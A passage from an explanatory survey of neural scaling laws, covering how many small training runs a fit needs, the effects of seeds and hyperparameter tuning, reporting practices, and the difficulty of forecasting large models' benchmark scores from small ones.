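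Varying the ratio of tokens to parameters also makes it possible to separate the size term from the data term. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, and both terms become powers of N. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio between the two terms changes by only 18% over a 15-fold range of model sizes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid et al., 2026) shows that such runs determine the combined height of the two terms well but not A and B separately. On the paper's set of model sizes, the confidence interval for A is about 10,000 times as wide as the one for the combined height.

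They recommend using two ratios that are far apart. For example, a developer with enough compute for 20 runs could train ten at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 400, with model sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla runs had ratios from 0.04 to 341, which easily passes their test, so too little spread in the ratios does not explain the trouble with the Chinchilla fit.

The experimental support for wider coverage is mixed. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters and compared a grid of sizes and data amounts with a narrow set of ratios between 1 and 5. The narrow set fit its own runs more closely (average R² of 0.985 against 0.953), but the grid predicted held-out runs better (0.932 against 0.837). The grid did better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, though these were not independent, because they reused the same training runs and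 varied the optimiser's random seed. When the researchers repeated the comparison on ten public collections of training runs, many of them with larger models, subsets with wider coverage did better only about half the time.

The choice of formula can also matter more when the runs cover less of the grid. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with one that has an extra exponent linking the size and data terms. The two had nearly equal errors far outside the fitted range when they were fitted to a full grid of runs. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the other formula's.

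Developers can also let an algorithm choose the runs. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks several plausible fits and picks the next run with the largest expected reduction in forecast uncertainty relative to its cost. The method often came close to the accuracy of fitting all available runs while using about 10% of the total training budget.

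## How many small training runs a scaling law needs

Even hundreds of runs left important quantities in the Chinchilla formula uncertain, and most researchers have far fewer. Many of the papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* did not state how many data points they used. Those that did used between 4 and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested how well scaling laws can be estimated from small sets of runs, using models that other people had already trained. They collected training losses for 485 language models in more than 40 families and used them to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws. The models in a family share an architecture and a source of training data and differ only in size and number of training tokens. The families include OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT, and Pythia, a set of open models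 built for research.

For each law, they set aside the largest model in the family, fitted the Chinchilla formula to some or all of the smaller ones, and predicted the largest model's loss at several checkpoints near the end of its training. They repeated this test of extrapolation across many families. They measured the absolute relative error, which is the gap between predicted and actual loss divided by the actual loss. Predicting 2.1 for a model whose loss is 2.0 gives an error of 5%.

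### The error that remains

The fitted curves typically had an error of about 4% at best, compared with an average of 18% for simple baselines that assumed the largest model would do no better than the smaller ones.

Choshen and colleagues argue that nobody should expect a scaling law's prediction error to be much less than 4%. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data, can differ in loss by up to 3.5%. They also found no widely adopted change to model design or training whose reported benefit was below 4%. They think even a law with an error of 20% can help with many decisions, because some choices have much larger effects. In one experiment they cite, doubling the training tokens changed the loss by about 4%, but a 30-fold increase changed it by 50%.

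For other purposes, 4% is a large error, nearly as large as the gap between the three Chinchilla fits compared earlier. Under the 240-point estimates, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 4% would take about 50 times the compute, so a law with this error is of little use for estimating how much compute a target loss requires. Comparing two designs may be easier, because an error that shifts both forecasts in the same direction partly cancels out. The absolute relative error doesn't include the error's direction, so it can't show how often this happens.

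### Why five models can be enough

Choshen and colleagues advise that "5 models is a safe bet", that more make the result more robust, and that the models can be small. Adding models usually reduced the error even when none of the new ones was larger. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest with an error below 10%.

Using larger models, closer in size to the target, also improved the forecast, but less consistently. Adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse, as with Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, because a single unusual run can skew the whole curve. This effect shrank as the fit included more models.

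Five models is a rule of thumb that Choshen and colleagues read off separate error charts for a few model families. They could not combine the families into one chart because the size ranges differed too much, and they do not estimate how often a law fitted to five models fails.

Five models can sometimes be enough, even though the formula has five parameters and five final losses alone would leave no degrees of freedom. Checkpoints help by providing more points per model. It also helps that the five parameters vary together across families, and three combinations of them account for 99.49% of the variation. A larger A tends to come with a larger α, and a larger B with a larger β.

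Choshen and colleagues conclude that scaling laws may have fewer degrees of freedom than the formula has parameters. But part of this apparent redundancy probably comes from how the formula is written, because a steeper curve through the same losses needs a larger A, as with B and β in the Chinchilla fits.

If model families scale alike, a forecaster can borrow some scaling-law parameters from earlier work and train even fewer models. Choshen and colleagues took A and α from a previous study and estimated the rest from checkpoints of one model. For OLMo, an open model family, the 1-billion-parameter model predicted the 7-billion one with an error below 1%. For OPT, forecasts of the 175-billion-parameter model from the 8.7-, 13- and 30-billion ones were off by 37%, 25% and 15%, respectively. The forecast from the 30-billion model had at least 15 times the error of the OLMo forecast, even though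 it covered a slightly smaller jump in size. Borrowing parameters assumes that the new family scales like the earlier ones, and a single model isn't enough to test that assumption.

### What checkpoints add

Many researchers fit scaling laws only to the final loss of each run, because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of the training steps) on a schedule tied to the run's planned length. A model halfway through a long run therefore tends to have a higher loss than one whose run was planned to end at that point.

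Despite this mismatch, Choshen and colleagues found that fitting to checkpoints from the whole run gave clearly better forecasts than fitting only to the end. The exception was the very beginning, where the loss often jumps around. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, excluding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. A developer with a larger budget can also train the target model partway and extrapolate its loss curve, but a reliable forecast may require up to 30% of the full run.

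The amount of training data D grows during a run while the model size N stays fixed, so a run's checkpoints show how the loss falls with more data. If unlucky starting values raise the whole curve, the shift cancels out in a comparison of two checkpoints from the same run. But N changes only between runs, so five models provide only five sizes, however many checkpoints they have. An unlucky run also shifts all the evidence about its model size in the same direction.

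This matters most for error bars. In the earlier example, fifty checkpoints from five runs counted as about 5.5 independent points. With 100 checkpoints per run instead of ten, the count is still about 5.5. An error bar calculated as if all 500 were independent would then be too narrow by a factor of about 9.5 for anything that depends on differences between runs, such as the exponent α. The data set of Choshen and colleagues contains 1.9 million recorded training steps from only 485 models.

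The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole runs, but this also fails with five models. About 10% of the resamples contain only one or two different sizes, and estimating E, A and α requires at least three. Five models can therefore be enough for a useful forecast but too few for a reliable error bar. The errors Choshen and colleagues measured in other families are probably a better guide to the uncertainty than an interval computed from the five models alone.

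*(Mis)Fitting* is less positive about checkpoints. Using them in its refits sometimes made the results more stable, but not consistently, and the effect depended on other choices. The two findings are compatible because Choshen and colleagues scored predictions of the loss, while *(Mis)Fitting* compared the recommended split between model size and data. Fits that predict similar losses can give different splits.

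### Unlucky seeds and poor tuning

Because one unusual run can badly distort a forecast, it would help to spot such runs before fitting. Choshen and colleagues tried to do this with cross-validation, predicting each model size from the others and expecting bad runs to be the hardest to predict. But in 58% of cases, removing the hardest-to-predict model gave a worse forecast of the target than removing any other model. A likely reason is that models at the edge of the range are both hard to predict from the rest and the most useful for extrapolation. Poor agreement with the other points is therefore not a good enough reason to drop a point.

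Training each size several times would show whether a seed gave an unusual result, but Choshen and colleagues prefer to use the compute for additional sizes, since each new size also gets a new seed. However, the scatter around the curve then mixes differences between seeds with errors in the curve's shape, and only repeated runs at the same size can separate the two.

Small models make it practical to repeat each training run with different random seeds. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, Richman (2026) trained each model of motor insurance claims with five seeds and averaged the five predictions. For the best type of model, the gap between the loss and its estimated floor shrank by about 25% with each doubling of the training data. If the seeds' effects are independent, averaging five predictions cuts the random variation by more than half. But the resulting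 curve describes averages of five models, which usually predict better than a single model. A prediction interval for a single future model would have to include the full variation between seeds.

Poor tuning is a more serious problem than unlucky seeds for very small models. Tuning means choosing good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that are fixed before training starts. Choshen and colleagues suggest making hyperparameters as different as possible between models, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that poorly tuned hyperparameters can hide the scaling law. They tried random combinations of hyperparameters at each scale, from 4 to 34 million parameters, and fitted laws to the best models. With 4 combinations per scale, no law was visible, and with 16 it was still too noisy to estimate. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated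 poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Small models need so many attempts because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The errors from bad settings don't average out, because bad settings can only raise the loss. They also raise it more for small models, so a curve fitted to poorly tuned runs will tend to be too steep and its forecast too optimistic.

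A single point in such a fit may therefore represent hundreds of runs. The recommendation of five models is based on published model families, most of them much larger, whose developers had presumably already tuned them.

Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues compared laws fitted to independent samples, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The laws gave similar predictions near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the fitted values of the irreducible loss varied widely.

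This uncertainty affected a design choice. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can normalise their internal values before or after each processing step. When Lourie and colleagues let the two designs have different irreducible losses, the fitted curves implied that normalising afterwards would eventually do better at scales beyond those tested, but normalising beforehand remained better when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. They recommend normalising beforehand, partly because it did better at scales close to those tested, where the curves are most reliable.

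### Choices that papers leave out

A reader can judge a scaling law only if its creators describe how they made it. Of the 51 papers that *(Mis)Fitting* surveyed, 45 reported a fitted law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Analysis code was available for 19, and scores or model checkpoints for 17. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Most did not check their law in any meaningful way, and those that did mainly compared their forecasts with the results of models a few orders of magnitude larger.

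Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer tested how much these details matter by fitting scaling laws to three collections of runs: the 245 points recovered from the Chinchilla paper, another team's published runs, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They changed one choice at a time and compared the recommended sizes of large models.

The choice of runs had some of the clearest effects. Fitting only runs with at most 18 training tokens per parameter gave a recommended ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP, while fitting only runs with at least 22 gave a ratio above 22. Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters also changed the recommended ratio greatly.

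Using one fixed learning rate for every model also gave very different scaling laws from tuning the rate for each model. One of the fixed rates produced the closest fit of all, so a close fit is weak evidence that the runs were well tuned.

The optimiser's starting point, which is chosen after training, had a large effect on some collections. Starting from the published Chinchilla parameters gave back almost the same parameters, even though a wider search found a better fit. Many optimisers reached similar answers, but the exceptions followed no obvious pattern. Changing the measure of misfit, for instance from Huber loss to squared error, had a smaller effect but still left a wide range of recommendations. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 gave the absurd result, in every variant, that the best amount of training data was a single data point.

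*(Mis)Fitting* proposes a checklist for papers on scaling laws. The main items are as follows.

| Stage | What to report |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The formula, its variables and fitted parameters, and the reasons for choosing it |
| Training | The number and sizes of models, the data for each, how hyperparameters were chosen, and how parameters and compute were counted |
| Data collection | Which checkpoints entered the fit, the measure of performance and test data, and any smoothing or interpolation |
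| Fitting | The measure of misfit, the optimiser and its starting values, any dropped points, and how the law was checked |

The checklist makes a fit easier to reproduce, but a fully documented law can still forecast badly. According to the survey, no known set of steps guarantees a law that forecasts well.

### Choosing a curve by its forecasts

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argue that researchers should choose a scaling law's parameters by how well they extrapolate. In their main example, they trained an image classifier and fitted its error rate with a power law plus a floor, using data up to 500 million training examples. They tried five exponents from −0.24 to −0.40, adjusting the other parameters each time. The five curves nearly coincided over the fitted range, where −0.24 fitted slightly better than the others,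 but −0.40 predicted the error best between 1 and 2 billion examples. With ten times as many examples, the part of the error above the floor would fall by 42% if the exponent were −0.24 and by 60% if it were −0.40.

They also compared four formulas on about 90 tasks, fitting each to the first half of the range and testing it on the second half. Their own formula, which allows for slow early improvement from the level of random guessing, did best on more than 70% of the image tasks. These forecasts reached only twice as far as the fitted data, so the ranking may not hold for the much longer extrapolations that developers need.

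*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2026) found the same conflict between fit and forecast in image models. The study used a method in which one network learns to match another's output for different views of an image. The researchers fitted laws to runs with up to 50 million image presentations and tested them on runs with up to 400 million. The table shows the average error, in percentage points of accuracy, for a three-parameter law based only on the amount of training and a six-parameter law that also includes how often images repeat.

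| Training images | Three parameters, fitted runs | Three parameters, held-out runs | Six parameters, fitted runs | Six parameters, held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.34 | 5.07 | 0.80 | 9.48 |
| YFCC15M | 0.33 | 1.29 | 0.19 | 2.24 |
| nuPlan | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| Maxar | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

The six-parameter law fitted the short runs better in all four cases, but forecast the long runs less accurately in three. The exception was Maxar, a collection of satellite images, which shows that the extra parameters can capture a real pattern. It was impossible to tell from the short runs alone whether the extra parameters would improve the forecast.

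When a researcher picks a curve by its forecast error on held-out runs, that error understates the error to expect on new runs, especially if the researcher tried many curves. An unbiased estimate requires a third group of runs, used neither to fit nor to choose the curve. Lourie and colleagues used models of up to 34 million parameters for fitting, 67 to 134 million for validation and 268 million for the final test.

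### Which runs to make

The same number of points can give a good or a bad scaling law depending on where they lie. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) shows this with 14 observations and a three-parameter formula. One set of four points nearly reproduces the curve fitted to all 14, while another set of four gives a clearly different curve. Identifying the good set this way requires all 14 observations. The paper's method trains some of the planned runs and uses a statistical model to predict the results of the rest. This saves compute, but the predictions should not count as additional data points when calculating an error bar.

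Lourie and colleagues expect a few widely spaced scales to be more informative than many close together. When they compared transformer designs, they fit each law to two sizes and checked it on a third. They also worked out how to divide a budget among scales. With M random attempts at tuning, the expected error at a scale shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter at that scale. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts if γ is 4, but only about 1.4 times as many if γ is 1.

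In their experiments γ fell towards 1 as models grew, so small models need the most attempts. Small models also take the least compute to train. When data grow in step with model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Sizes near the middle of the range need less precision because they have little influence on the slope. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tried this plan. It fixes the allocation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues choose each run based on earlier results.

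*Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) addresses the related problem of forecasting the best hyperparameters for a large model. It assumes that the best value of a hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, follows a power law in model size and amount of data, and aims to estimate that law efficiently from small runs.

### How often the intervals are right

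Error bars on scaling laws can leave out the most important sources of error. Barseghyan and colleagues report 95% intervals for their laws' average errors on the held-out runs. For the three-parameter law on ImageNet, the interval runs from 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points. They computed it by resampling the 23 held-out results 10,000 times without refitting the law, so it measures how much the average depends on which held-out runs they included and leaves out uncertainty in the fit.

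Barseghyan and colleagues point out that these intervals omit the uncertainty from random seeds and from fitting the law. They trained every model with a single seed, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between seeds. Runs with different training budgets could also share their early training before branching off, but the bootstrap treated them as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals indicate.

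The direct way to check an interval is to count how often it contains the outcome. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a neural network that uses the first 20% of a training run to forecast the model's later accuracy on various tasks. After training on 144 earlier runs, the network predicted ranges that should contain 80% of outcomes. They contained 77.6%, or 74.6% in a version without information about the loss. If the errors were normally distributed, the ranges would have to be about 5% and 12% wider, respectively, to reach 80%.

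That coverage is close to the target for a forecasting method, and it fits the earlier advice to base intervals on past forecast errors. But the network learned how much accuracy tends to deviate by training on 144 complete runs, and five small models are not enough to learn this from. The coverage is also an average over many tasks and models, so it could be considerably lower for an unfamiliar architecture.

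## Predicting a large model's benchmark scores from small ones

The scaling laws discussed so far mostly predict loss. Developers can use loss to plan a training run, but they can't tell from it whether the model will write working code or pass an exam. For that they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. Predicting a benchmark score from loss adds another source of error, often larger than the error in the loss forecast.

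### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known early forecasts of this kind were for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two of them. The first was for the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not part of the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the final loss was close to the curve.

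The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The models in this fit had used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, the average is over problems, and α and k are positive constants.

Taking the logarithm of the pass rate makes weak models more informative, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. But it takes thousands of attempts to measure a pass rate of 0.1%, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore fitted only the problems that every model solved at least once. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the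 other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecasts before training ended, so this was a proper held-out test. But it tested each method on only one large model, and the report doesn't give the size of the forecast errors. The forecasts also exclude the problems that small models can't solve, where a new ability would show up.

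Even a perfect forecast of the average log pass rate does not determine the ordinary score. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and solves the second 1% of the time, while another solves each 10% of the time. Both have the same average log pass rate, but the first model's ordinary score is 50.5% and the second's is 10%.

OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that would have misled forecasters. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. The prompt contains examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, followed by a question in which the outcome went the other way. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

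### Llama 3's two-step forecast

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast that uses loss as an intermediate quantity. The training runs in its scaling ladder used from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The flagship model, with 405 billion parameters, used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of those runs.

1. Meta fitted a straight line relating training compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, which is the model's loss on those answers alone. For this step, it used only the best-sized model at each compute budget, so the fit had one point per budget rather than one per run.
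2. It then fitted an S-curve relating this loss to the share of questions answered correctly. Here it added the older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used roughly 80 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder.

On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, the forecast only slightly underestimated the flagship's score.

This was possible largely because the Llama 2 models provided scores at losses that no model in the ladder had reached. Meta had to assume that loss and score were related in the same way for both generations, even though Llama 2 had different training data and a different tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens).

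The ARC Challenge score was probably also easy to predict. The flagship scored 96.9% after fine-tuning, and an S-curve is almost flat at that height. If the ceiling is 100%, the slope at 97% is about a ninth of the slope at the midpoint, so a sizeable error in the first step would hardly have changed the predicted score.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Benchmark scores have a floor, which is about 25% for a model that guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions and about 0% for a weak model on questions that require a written answer. Many models of different sizes can score at this floor. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports near-random accuracy for small to medium-sized models on HumanEval, the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their loss on the correct answers still improved predictably.

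Scores also have a ceiling, which may be below 100% because some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. If a forecaster assumes that scores can reach 100% but the true limit is 90%, the forecast will be too high for strong models, and data from small models can't reveal the mistake.

Between the floor and the ceiling, scoring rules can turn steady progress into a sudden jump. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right and has the same chance of success on each. If that chance rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A measure that gives credit for each token would show a steady rise.

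According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. They depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and each of the three others 10%, it answers correctly. If one of the wrong options has 25% instead, the model answers incorrectly, although its loss on the correct option is the same. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

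Scores are also noisier than loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on single tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models. Bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, generally gave smoother curves for the same tasks.

### An S-curve seen from the floor

A made-up example shows how little a forecaster can learn from models near the floor. Suppose the score on a four-option test follows the S-curve

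score = 25 + 75/(1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the midpoint and k is the steepness. The table shows three such curves, and the forecaster has trained models only up to 10^21 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | k = 3, midpoint 3×10^22 | k = 1.5, midpoint 10^24 | k = 1, midpoint 3×10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| 10^20 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 25.3% |
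| 10^21 | 25.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 10^22 | 38.7% | 28.6% | 27.2% |
| 10^23 | 86.3% | 38.7% | 30.7% |
| 10^24 | 99.2% | 62.5% | 38.7% |

The three curves are at most 0.3 percentage points apart for the models the forecaster has, but their midpoints differ by a factor of 1,000. At 10^24 FLOP, one curve predicts a nearly perfect score and another predicts 39%.

Far below the midpoint, the score above chance is almost exactly 75e^(k(x − m)). The score of the model at 10^21 FLOP therefore only tells us that k(x − m) is about −4.5, which fits a steep curve with a near midpoint as well as a shallow curve with a distant one. Estimating k and m separately would require the smaller models' scores, but on a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 25% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Reducing this to 0.1 points would take about 190,000 questions. Testing a model at 10^22 FLOP would rule out the steep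 curve, but the predictions of the other two curves would still be only one standard error apart.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter S-curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score of almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

Even ranking models that score near zero takes a lot of data. Van Adrichem and colleagues had seven models, with AIME scores between 0.06% and 0.81%, each attempt every problem 4,096 times to establish their true order.

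### How often scores follow a simple trend

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. If ten tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at a different scale, no single jump is predictable from the scores before it. But if the jumps are evenly spaced, the average score rises in ten small steps, close to a straight line. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) measured the difference on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. For forecasts across one order of magnitude of compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

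In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models and plotted the scores on each task against validation loss, the loss on text set aside from training. For 18 tasks, or 39%, the scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved abruptly.

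The 39% is the share of tasks that a simple curve describes well, though people sometimes cite it as if it were the success rate of forecasts. Some of the irregular tasks followed an S-curve, which a forecaster might be able to extrapolate once the models are well above the floor. A task with a regular trend so far could also depart from it at larger scales.

The trend also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho used a reading-comprehension task, CoQA, to compare models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. Either collection could look better, depending on whether they measured validation loss on C4 or on computer code.

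They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores followed a clean trend while the other's changed direction. The groups used different models, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was easier to see in the other group's results, which covered a wider range.

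Results are more regular when the training data stay the same. In their later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining loss then corresponds to capability even when models differ in size, architecture and training settings. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also found that average accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss, across several model sizes and ways of stretching limited data.

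### A more optimistic result from Apple

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the view that benchmark scores are unpredictable. At Apple, they trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they skip the loss and predict the score Q directly from compute:

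−log Q = A/C^α

This formula is close to OpenAI's for HumanEval, except that it uses the logarithm of the average score rather than the average of the logarithms. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it is an S-curve that is always steepest at a score of 37%. It is much easier to fit to weak models because it has only two adjustable parameters, but the forecast then relies heavily on the curve having this shape.

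For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that chance level became zero. They estimated chance level from ten tiny models instead of assuming, say, 25%. The accuracy of this estimate matters most for models that score near chance. If a model appears to be 5 points above chance, a one-point error in the chance level changes its apparent progress by 20%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Errors averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a test of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. They also compared the direct law with two-step methods similar to Meta's. The direct law's average error was 1.5 points, while the two-step methods' were 4.4 and 4.7. They argue that errors in the first step carry over into the second and grow. However, their two-step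 fits included nothing comparable to Meta's Llama 2 models, so the second step had to extrapolate further beyond its data.

This result contradicts the 39% figure less than it may seem to. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks and one training recipe, and fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance, and only 8 of the 12 benchmarks rose more than 10 points above it. They conclude that scores become predictable only above an amount of compute that differs by task, and only for a fixed mixture of training data.

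Their forecasts also extrapolated much less far than those for GPT-4 and Llama 3, which covered factors of 1,000 and 3,800. They report average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals. A second law, which treats model size and training data as separate inputs, had an average error of 0.9 points on the runs used to fit it and 1.8 points on held-out runs, so error bars based on the fitted runs alone would have been too narrow.

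### Trends that changed direction

In the cases so far, forecasters knew that larger models would do better. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers tested submissions on several model families from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, with training compute from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and kept some of these families private so that contestants couldn't tailor their tasks to them. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes.

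One winning task, Memo Trap, asks for a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models have memorized more quotations and were more likely to give the familiar ending. McKenzie and colleagues attribute other cases to models copying bad patterns from their training data, to misleading examples in the prompt, and to easier tasks that a model can confuse with the intended one.

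Most of these trends held across the majority of the model families, over about five orders of magnitude of compute, which is usually good evidence for a trend. But Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only 4 of the 11 tasks still showed a steady decline. Performance fell and then rose on 6 tasks, and rose throughout on 1.

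Wei and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier distractor task, such as completing the quotation in Memo Trap. Small models can do neither task and score around chance. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so their scores fall, while large models ignore it and do the real task. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

The evidence for a U-shape is also thin, since it comes from only four PaLM models. On several tasks, the largest model did no better than the smallest. The trend also depended on the prompt, since adding one worked example made the four remaining declines flat or U-shaped.

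The contest selected tasks for their downward trends, so 6 reversals in 11 tasks is not a reliable estimate of how often trends reverse in general. Upward trends can also reverse. On Prompt Injection, a task that tests whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later instructions, McKenzie and colleagues found that performance first improved with scale and then got worse.

### Curves with breaks

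Simple power laws can't change direction, and they can't describe a long flat stretch followed by a sudden improvement. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that can do both. It joins several power laws smoothly at points called breaks. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure of performance (such as error rate), x is the scale (such as compute), and a is the limit that y approaches. Without the last factor, this is an ordinary power law with three parameters, a, b and c₀. The break adds three more parameters. Its location is d, the change in slope is c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. Each additional break multiplies the second term by another factor of the same kind, so a curve with two breaks has nine parameters.

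When x is much smaller than d, the factor is close to 1 and the curve follows the first power law. When x is much larger, the factor is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent changes from c₀ to c₀ + c₁. If c₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than c₀, the curve reverses direction.

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on the benchmark collection that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had compiled. It extrapolated better than any of four simpler formulas on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. But in Apple's tests, the version with one break and the two-parameter law each forecast better on 6 of the 12 benchmarks, and the two-parameter law had a slightly lower average error.

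Fitting six parameters takes a lot of data. Under the AICc criterion described earlier, a break must cut the sum of squared residuals by more than 99% to justify its three extra parameters when there are ten points, but only by about 27% when there are thirty. Caballero and colleagues tried the formula on published scores for the eight sizes of GPT-3, fitting seven and predicting the largest. This worked for some tasks, but they say many others would need considerably more than seven points. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest holding out the largest of the fitted points and picking the number that predicts them best.

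A break beyond the data is a harder problem, because it may have no detectable effect on the points before it. Suppose a break at 10^22 FLOP adds 0.4 to the exponent, and the largest model so far used 10^21 FLOP. If the break is very gradual (f = 1), it already lowers the reducible part of the error, y − a, by about 4% at 10^21 FLOP, which a precise experiment might detect. With f = 0.5 the effect is 0.2%, and with f = 0.1 it is less than a billionth of a percent. At 10^24 FLOP, the reducible error in all three cases is about 84% below the value that the first power law predicts.

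Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this limit with small models that learned to add four-digit numbers. The error started to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. Although they averaged more than 1,000 runs at each data size, they could extrapolate the curve accurately only after including points from runs with at least 720 examples. With simulated data that had no noise, they still needed points up to about 415 examples. They conclude that nobody currently has a way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

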